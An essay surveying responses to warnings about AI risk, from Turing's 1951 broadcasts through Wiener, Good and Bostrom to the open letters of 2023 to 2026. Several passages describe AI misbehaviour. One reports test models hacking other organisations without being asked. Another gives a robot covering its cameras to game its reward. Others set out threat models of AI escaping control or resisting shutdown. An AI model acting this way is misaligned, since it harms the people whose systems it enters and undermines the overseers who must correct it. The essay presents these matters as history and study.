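# How experts, companies, governments and the public have responded to warnings about AI risk

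## Warnings, responses and how they can be studied

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine systems that turn inputs into predictions, text, images, recommendations or actions, sometimes with little human help. People have warned about it for about as long as it has existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and in September 2026 the head of Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models, said the whole industry needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

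A warning is a public claim that AI could cause serious harm, usually made with a request that someone act. A response is whatever experts, companies, governments or the public say or do afterwards. Doing nothing also counts as a response, and it is sometimes the right one because a warning can be wrong. How well people respond to warnings is a separate question from how large the danger is.

### The harms people warn about

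Some warnings concern misuse, in which a person uses AI to hurt others, for example by running scams, breaking into computers or getting help with a biological weapon. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts worked on. Defenders need the same skill to patch those vulnerabilities, so limiting it would hinder them as well as attackers.

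Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. The review by Bengio and colleagues uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. The most extreme scenarios involve existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The review concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control, but its evidence dated from before December 2025, so it could not take into account the July 2026 disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations during tests.

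Other harms are already happening. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists, describes deepfake pornography, whose targets are overwhelmingly women, and a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Present harms can be hard to measure. The report cites one study in which employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and another, from Denmark, that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

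These harms overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate 24 separate risks, and acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon fits two of their categories. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a split among the people who warn about AI, between an "AI-Ethics community" focused on immediate harms and an "AI-Safety community" focused on existential ones. It matters which camp a warning comes from, because a government's law on biased hiring software would not address a warning about extinction.

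Experts disagree about AI risk partly because the evidence is uneven. Fraud and hacking leave victims and records. For loss of control, researchers have laboratory studies, models and theoretical argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examined where the arguments of optimists and pessimists diverge. It used language models to identify the premises in guests' reasoning about AI across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, and then compared the two groups. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

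Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, which are partly about whether an artificial friend counts as a friend, but Koçak and colleagues had too few cases there to be sure. The guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of experts. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, new evidence could narrow much of the dispute over existential risk, though the best evidence about a forecast comes only when the predicted time arrives.

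### From a warning to a result

Researchers who study storms, wars and epidemics have long known that an accurate warning may have no effect. Taylor, Siu and colleagues write in *Predictors of barriers to responding to severe weather warnings* that people must receive a severe weather warning, understand it and act on it for it to work. Warnings about AI require more steps, because most people who hear them cannot do much about the risk themselves. People have to hear the warning, believe it and rank it against their other concerns. Someone with power has to decide what to do, someone has to carry out the decision, and others have to be able to check what was done.

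A hypothetical case shows the points at which a warning can fail. An engineer finds that an AI agent her company sells for running power grids sometimes shuts down a substation without logging it. She writes to the energy regulator and asks for a rule that a person must approve every shutdown. Her letter may sit in a general inbox that nobody reads. An official may read it but not believe it after learning that she is about to join a competitor. Another may believe it but give it low priority during a winter fuel shortage. The regulator's board may take it up and then drop it because its lawyers doubt that it has the power to make such a rule. Or the board may adopt the rule, and the company may add an approval screen that tired operators click through without looking. If the approval records never leave the company, nobody outside will find out that operators are doing this.

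Not every stop is a mistake. If the engineer misread the logs, the official who doubted her was right, though perhaps for a poor reason.

People who give warnings tend to underestimate how hard it is to be believed. Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings about war at King's College London, points out that senior officials hear warnings constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for what the warner stands to gain. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, found that the most effective warners tended to have a good track record, earlier personal contact with the decision-makers and a broadly similar political outlook, though none of these makes a warning truer. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* adds that a warning shifts some responsibility to its recipients, who may see it as an attempt to deflect blame. The public may see a company's warnings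 about its own products in the same way.

Ranking is a separate step because a person can believe a warning completely and still care more about other things. Social scientists call an issue's importance relative to others its salience. Meyer thinks it helps at the point of decision if the warning comes with options. His example is the Imperial College model of COVID-19, which showed British ministers how death rates might develop under each policy they were discussing. But experts who propose something politically unthinkable can lose their credibility.

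The last steps in responding to a warning get less attention than the first ones. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness and that some have no means of measurement.

### What makes a decision informed

An informed decision is one made by people who know the main evidence and objections, have real options, and can later check what happened. Readers can use five questions to apply this definition to any case, whether the people deciding heeded or rejected the warning.

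- Was the evidence available to those deciding? According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive the safety data that AI developers choose to share. A regulator can study every page it gets and still fall short here.
- Did they hear the objections? Meyer wants leaders to put probing questions to experts who bring reassuring news, and to give officials informal ways to dissent. The same goes for a government that accepts an alarming claim without asking a sceptic.
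- Did they have real options? Early in 2020, by one account that Meyer cites, lockdowns like those in China and Italy seemed inconceivable for Britain, so nobody studied them in depth. A choice between a total ban and nothing is not much of a choice either.
- Could outsiders check compliance? Leading developers have begun to hold back models that pass certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves, without outside verification.
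- Could they revise the decision? A company that delays a release can change its mind next month. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download cannot recall them.

No decision about AI will clearly pass all five. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The United Nations (2026) gave a starker warning about waiting when it released its panel's findings, saying that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. The first question must therefore be about the evidence people could have had at the time. It must also allow for decisions made under uncertainty, including the decision to wait, which needs the same justification as acting.

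A well-informed decision can turn out badly. Suppose ten regulators each face a different hazard with a true one-in-ten chance of disaster, and all ten pay for precautions. On average, nine of them will have paid to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway, and they will look foolish. Critics accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009 when the outbreak proved much milder than expected, but that alone does not show that officials chose badly given what they knew. Similarly, if a minister discards a warning unread and no disaster follows, the minister was lucky, and the outcome is no reason to treat other warnings the same way.

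### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest evidence about warnings is the case report, an account of one episode drawn from documents, interviews and news coverage. A good one shows who knew what and when, which no survey can. Its main weakness is that it can't show what would have happened without the warning. Suppose a thousand scientists sign a letter calling for a law, and a parliament passes one six months later. The letter may have caused the law, or the bill may already have been in draft for a year. After the first wave of COVID-19, Professor Jonathan Ball wondered whether politicians would have taken the virus more seriously if more scientists had gone on television to frighten people. The idea is reasonable, but it can't be tested.

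Case reports also tend to cover an unrepresentative set of cases, because writers start from disasters and look for someone who saw them coming. They seldom study alarms that came to nothing, and a warning that people heeded in time can look like a false alarm afterwards. Meyer and his co-authors, who studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, found that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade people.

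Comparing cases helps with both problems. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied how three states and three international organisations handled warnings about four conflicts. When two governments respond differently to the same approaching war, the war alone cannot explain their responses. Historical studies extend the comparison by setting AI alongside older dangerous technologies. They show what people managed to do about those technologies over decades, and how it turned out. But cases differ in many ways at once, and researchers can reach the conclusion they want by choosing which cases to compare.

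An experiment can estimate how people would have responded without a warning by including a comparison group that doesn't receive one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction, was for the comparison group. Everyone rated nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading. Because the passages were assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups would suggest that the passages caused it. The drawback is that rating statements minutes after reading a page is very different from voting or setting a budget. The whole survey also had only 111 experts, so fewer than 30 read each passage, which was enough to detect a big shift in opinion but probably not a modest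 one.

An audit of conduct compares what an organisation promised with what it did. This is the best evidence about the last two steps, carrying out and checking, because it does not rely on anyone's stated intentions. However, auditors need access. The United Nations panel notes that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods of AI safety evaluation. Outsiders have nothing like the independent testing that is normal for medicines and aircraft. If an auditor finds no sign that a company kept a promise, the company may have broken it, or the auditor may not have had access to the evidence.

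Expert surveys gather judgements from people who know the subject and show how much they disagree. They are especially prone to selection effects, which arise when the people who answer differ from those who do not. For example, if 300 of 1,000 experts are worried, and 20% of the worried experts reply but only 7% of the others do, the survey gets 60 worried answers and 49 others. Worried experts would then make up 55% of the replies, although they are only 30% of the whole group. The bias could just as easily run the other way if worried experts were tired of questionnaires and replied less often.

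Response rates that low are common. Field wrote to 1,090 people and 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from Field's own fellowship programme. A main finding of the survey was that the experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety. Fellows of a safety programme are likely both to know the concepts and to worry, so including them produces some of that pattern even if the other respondents don't show it. The fellows were only about 9% of the sample, though, and may not explain all of it. The pattern also doesn't show whether people became worried before or after learning the concepts.

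Saeri and colleagues surveyed a larger panel of 272 experts and used a more careful procedure, with three rounds in which participants saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their minds. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and the researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than experts in general. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. The panel members were specialists in AI risk with no proven record of forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes far higher odds than proven forecasters do.

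Opinion polls can avoid part of this problem, because the pollster chooses whom to ask and can weight the answers to match the population. They are the only practical way to learn what millions of people think. But answering a poll doesn't commit people to anything, and their answers shift with the wording of the questions. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may still care more about rent and hospitals, so a poll that asks only about belief is a poor guide to whether the issue will affect how people vote.

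## Early warnings and their reception, 1951 to 2017

Between 1951 and 1965, mathematicians set out most of the main arguments about losing control of AI. The sceptics' main reply dates from the same period.

### Turing on the radio

Turing talked about machines overtaking people in two BBC radio talks. The first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", was broadcast on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, a highbrow station where a typical broadcast had about 90,000 listeners (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Turing reasoned that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He considered the danger remote and expected that, if it came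 at all, it would come within the next thousand years.

Turing (1951) gave the more drastic prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He did not call for any action in either talk, so the authorities had no request to accept or refuse.

Ten days before Turing's May talk, the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree opened the series with the standard objection. He told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and quoted the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who had said that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

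### The dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked Lovelace's view in the journal *Science*. ABC News' summary of his warning is that machines would pursue their own objectives and people could not stop them. What Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, mainly feared was a machine that pursued the objective people had given it. His argument ran roughly as follows:

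1. People assume that nothing can come out of a machine that they did not put in, and that they will therefore always be able to correct it.
2. This is false of machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.
3. Machines act faster than people. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but only long after it has finished its task.
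4. Being able to stop a machine is therefore not enough, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in.
5. Machines take their goals literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

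He concluded that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want before they start it, if it is fast and they cannot easily interrupt it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener described, replied in *Science* four months later. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except when it occasionally malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, it cannot do any of the things people fear until someone tells it how.

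Samuel made a longer version of his case in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* magazine article for which Burck interviewed the leading researchers. Samuel said his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no knowledge that a person couldn't have. He thought programs might one day rewrite their own rules or design more powerful machines, but people would first have to show them how, and would understand more as a result. He allowed one exception, a machine built to be as complex as the brain, which he considered about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, but the average figures and prices in the article give only about $10 billion.

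The two men were partly addressing different questions. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own, but its "subsidiary intentions" still ruin its owner. Samuel could be right about where a machine's goals come from, and the machine could still be dangerous.

Much of Wiener's argument has held up. Developers still struggle to specify what they want, and AI agents take actions their makers did not foresee. In tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the companies' models hacked other organisations without being asked to. But Wiener gave a weak argument that a program able to beat its author could also escape its author's control, since Samuel could end a game whenever he liked. Wiener also gave no probabilities or dates, and proposed little beyond care and imagination.

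Samuel was right that blaming the machine can hide human decisions. According to ABC News, some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. Samuel's claim that people must understand a task to program it has proved wrong. Engineers now choose the data and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, until the network performs well. Engineers often cannot explain how it does so. This is close to the exception that Samuel thought very unlikely, though it did not require a copy of the brain.

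Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see how much good computers did. This was a fair description of the computers of 1981, but weak evidence about the much more capable ones that Wiener had worried about.

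### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. In 1960 IBM asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network of the kind Samuel dismissed, and he decided that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces the warning in Good's 1965 paper to that work.

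Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

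As Barrat points out, people who quote this passage often leave out the condition. They also leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion could lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

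The first step follows from Good's definition, since a machine better than people at everything intellectual is better at designing machines. The explosion needs a further assumption, that machines get better at design faster than the remaining problems get harder. New designs also need chips, electricity and experiments, which take time however clever the designer is. Good did not show that these limits would be minor. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes his incorrect prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

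Good reversed his view in a 1998 biographical note for an award, writing that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death in 2009.

People still read Turing, Wiener and Good because they were famous and their subject became important, which makes the early warnings look better than they were. The same issue of *Fortune* shows a more mixed record. A group called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution feared that computers would cause intolerable unemployment. Burck disagreed, and he turned out to be right over the following decades. Optimists also got their dates wrong. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover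 an important theorem, but both took decades longer than that.

Burck also discussed a now little-known warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that people would let computers make moral and military decisions for them. He granted that they had a point, but took the existence of such warnings as evidence that people would probably heed them. By that reasoning, every warning would be reassuring. He also argued that any company that gave up its judgement to a machine would lose out to its competitors. Good came to believe that competition would have the opposite effect. Competition can hurt a company that sells a bad product and still push it to release a dangerous one early, so whether Burck or Good is right depends on who is harmed by a mistake.

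### The profession responds

More than four decades after Good's paper, the main professional body for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), examined the question formally. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. About two dozen established researchers took part, including Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. None of the best-known advocates of the intelligence explosion did. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

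According to a summary quoted by Yampolskiy (2021) in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", but recommended more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. The members had read earlier writings on the subject, but the summary included neither probabilities nor detailed reasons, so it is hard to tell whether their judgement was poor or was reasonable given the evidence in 2009.

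The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest account of the worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom argued that such a system could combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. If it improved quickly enough, people might be unable to correct it.

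Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book. In the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less convinced, and in his review he proposed telling the machine to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Today's language models can apply an instruction like that surprisingly well, and Bostrom's critics deserve credit for suspecting that machines could learn what people mean. But a model that understands the instruction may still not follow it when it conflicts with another goal.

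In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people eventually signed the open letter that followed. It called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction, though an attached list of research priorities discussed loss of control. The signatories included Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich, all from the sceptical panel of 2009, and Yann LeCun, who has consistently doubted that AI threatens humanity.

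A person who thought disaster very unlikely could still sign an open letter because they wanted better research. Yampolskiy nevertheless cites such letters as evidence of a broad consensus on AI risk.

That March, Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

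Two years later the institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of those present had supported. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI were among the signatories. The principles included no means of enforcing them or checking whether developers followed them.

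### Sorting and testing the objections

Yampolskiy's survey lists 35 objections to worrying about AI in six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list is useful, but Yampolskiy is not neutral. He compares some critics to climate change deniers and discounts the views of AI researchers who do not specialise in safety. Counting only safety specialists as experts skews expert opinion, because most people who work on a danger already think it is real. He is right to raise conflicts of interest, since AI companies profit from playing down risk, but researchers who depend on AI safety grants have an interest too.

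Some sceptics said the danger was too far off to worry about, as Ng did when he compared it to overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without asking what anyone will breathe there. The reply looks stronger in 2026, when companies sell agents that carry out long tasks and test models have broken into real companies' computers. Still, superintelligence has not arrived, and sceptics were right to distrust Good's predicted date for it.

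The computer scientist Michael Littman made a better version of the objection in 2015, when he compared safety research to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His objection has partly held up, because much early work was about a hypothetical machine that calculates how to maximise one fixed goal, while today's leading systems learn first from huge amounts of human text. But some of the early research did carry over, and people cannot know in advance which research will.

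Some arguments that dangerous AI is technically impossible have failed. One is that AI cannot hurt anyone because it has no body, but hacking can cause harm without one. The claim that AI cannot produce novel plans is hard to maintain now that AI systems find new mathematical proofs. The claim that a very capable AI would not make stupid mistakes has also held up poorly, because current systems can do expert work and still misread a simple request. It is still an open question whether superintelligence is possible and whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

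Turing raised the idea in 1951 that AI could easily be switched off, and Wiener's reply is still the best one. In the 2026 tests, the power switch did not help because nobody used it before the models had got into other organisations' systems. The tests do not show that a model can keep running when its developer wants to shut it down, which would take further abilities. A switch is also less useful once thousands of people have downloaded a model, since each has a separate copy.

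**Harmful to research.** Some researchers feared that talk of danger would bring restrictions or frighten funders. When Yampolskiy and a co-author wrote about people deliberately building malevolent AI, senior colleagues contacted them, worried that the paper might hurt the field's funding. The warnings of 2014 to 2017 did not frighten funders away, and investment in AI grew quickly in those years. Strict laws could still slow research, but whether that would be harmful depends on how large the risk is.

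### What the warnings changed

The most visible change was new funding for safety research. Days after the 2015 letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and already advised the institute, so he may have made the gift without the letter.

Research agendas changed too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned a general worry into problems that engineers could work on. It describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so covers its cameras, a testable version of Wiener's bottle factory. The lead author, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic. The same year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied how to train a system so that it does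 not learn to resist interruption. By then a researcher could work on loss of control and publish the results as ordinary computer science, which would have been much harder in 2009.

None of this slowed the development of AI. The warnings may even have sped it up, because Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 partly out of concern about who would build advanced AI and how. They announced $1 billion in pledges, a hundred times Musk's gift for safety research, although the nonprofit received far less. In June 2017, five months after the Asilomar conference, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with great care, and said that this was not happening.

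## Open letters on AI risk and what followed them, 2023 to 2026

An open letter is an easy way to give a warning. The organisers write a short text, collect well-known names in private and publish both together, so that journalists have a story on the first day. The signatures also show experts who had worried privately how many colleagues agree with them. But the more precisely the organisers say who should do what, the fewer people will sign. Between 2023 and 2026, the organisers of four letters balanced precision against the number of signatures in different ways.

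### What the signatories asked for

The most precise request came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. It called for a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, and it asked governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on sale.

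By 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total at over 50,000 within two months. The institute's page shows 31,810, perhaps because the institute left out names it could not confirm.

No developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training a rival model, Gemini. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six-month pause he had called for would have ended.

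In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories when it was released. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

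The one-sentence statement does not say who should act or what they should do, so the three executives could sign it and continue building AI. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", meaning that experts would know of one another's concern. Later that year, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The statement set no standard for judging whether these steps were enough.

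The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Only governments could enforce such a ban, but the text does not name any. It also leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and how much public support is enough.

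Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the other signatories. A Center for AI Safety newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute's websites have since shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015, presumably on different dates. According to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, had signed, but nobody in the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had.

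Eleven months after the launch, Anthony Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). As head of the institute, he would have had good reason to report any further progress.

The fourth letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, targeted a single company and appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power". It does not specify how, so investors refusing the shares, employees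 resigning and legislators passing a law could all fit the request.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports some more specific charges from the Center for AI Safety, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The two lobbying charges are compatible, but the statement does not name a bill that readers could check. The center also described its own role inconsistently. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) says the center "joined" the coalition, but six days later its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said it had led the statement.

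*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. By 24 November, over 1,000 had. They included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, a record. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and that it remained true to its vision. The statement did not address the individual charges.

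### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether the people who had signed the pause letter agreed with it. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven responded, and the students spoke to 21. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers weeks before publication, so it had probably invited most of the early signatories the students contacted.

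Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

People signed the letter because they thought competition was driving AI development too fast, and they wanted to say so in public. Some hoped to help developers who wanted to be more careful. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach regulators. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if nobody paused.

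Most interviewees did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warn about. Job losses came up in most interviews. Vardi expected phishing emails to multiply and improve. The South African computer scientist Benjamin Rosman worried that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics, was angry about how companies treat the poorly paid workers who screen disturbing posts. Reiner feared that a few companies would become more powerful than the largest states. James Koppel, a software specialist, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems.

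The signatories also disagreed about what to do. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted OpenAI only to let others examine its data and methods, not to stop its work. Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT professor, each raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The signatories' disagreements with the letter were mostly about its request. The letter asks whether machines should flood people with propaganda and automate away their jobs, and most interviewees shared its premise that developers do not understand their own systems. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), cited Norbert Wiener's old point that a machine may achieve what people asked for rather than what they wanted.

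Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, and they acknowledge that the sample was small and biased. Only 26% of the people they emailed responded, and those with complicated views may have been more eager to explain themselves. The interviews also took place after it was clear no lab would stop, so people who had hoped for a pause may have remembered themselves as more realistic than they were. The paper shows that people signed for very different reasons, but not how common each reason was among the tens of thousands who signed.

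### The main objections

Andrew Ng, who had dismissed such fears in 2015, called the pause a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in. The signatories had asked governments to step in if the labs refused. The institute replied that the pause would affect only a very small group of developers. But the letter does not explain how anyone would verify a pause. A lab could have stopped training, spent the six months buying chips and collecting data, and then trained a bigger model than it otherwise would have.

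Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory whom the students interviewed, thought a pause unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to stop. The labs still had this problem three years later. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending development of the most advanced AI, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that this condition is widely considered nearly impossible to meet soon. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that in July 1,134 employees of AI developers called for new tools that could slow automated AI development. Ng was right that a pause was impractical in 2023. But if nobody can check whether companies have paused, that is also a reason to develop ways to check, and the signatories could reasonably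 say that governments should have started then.

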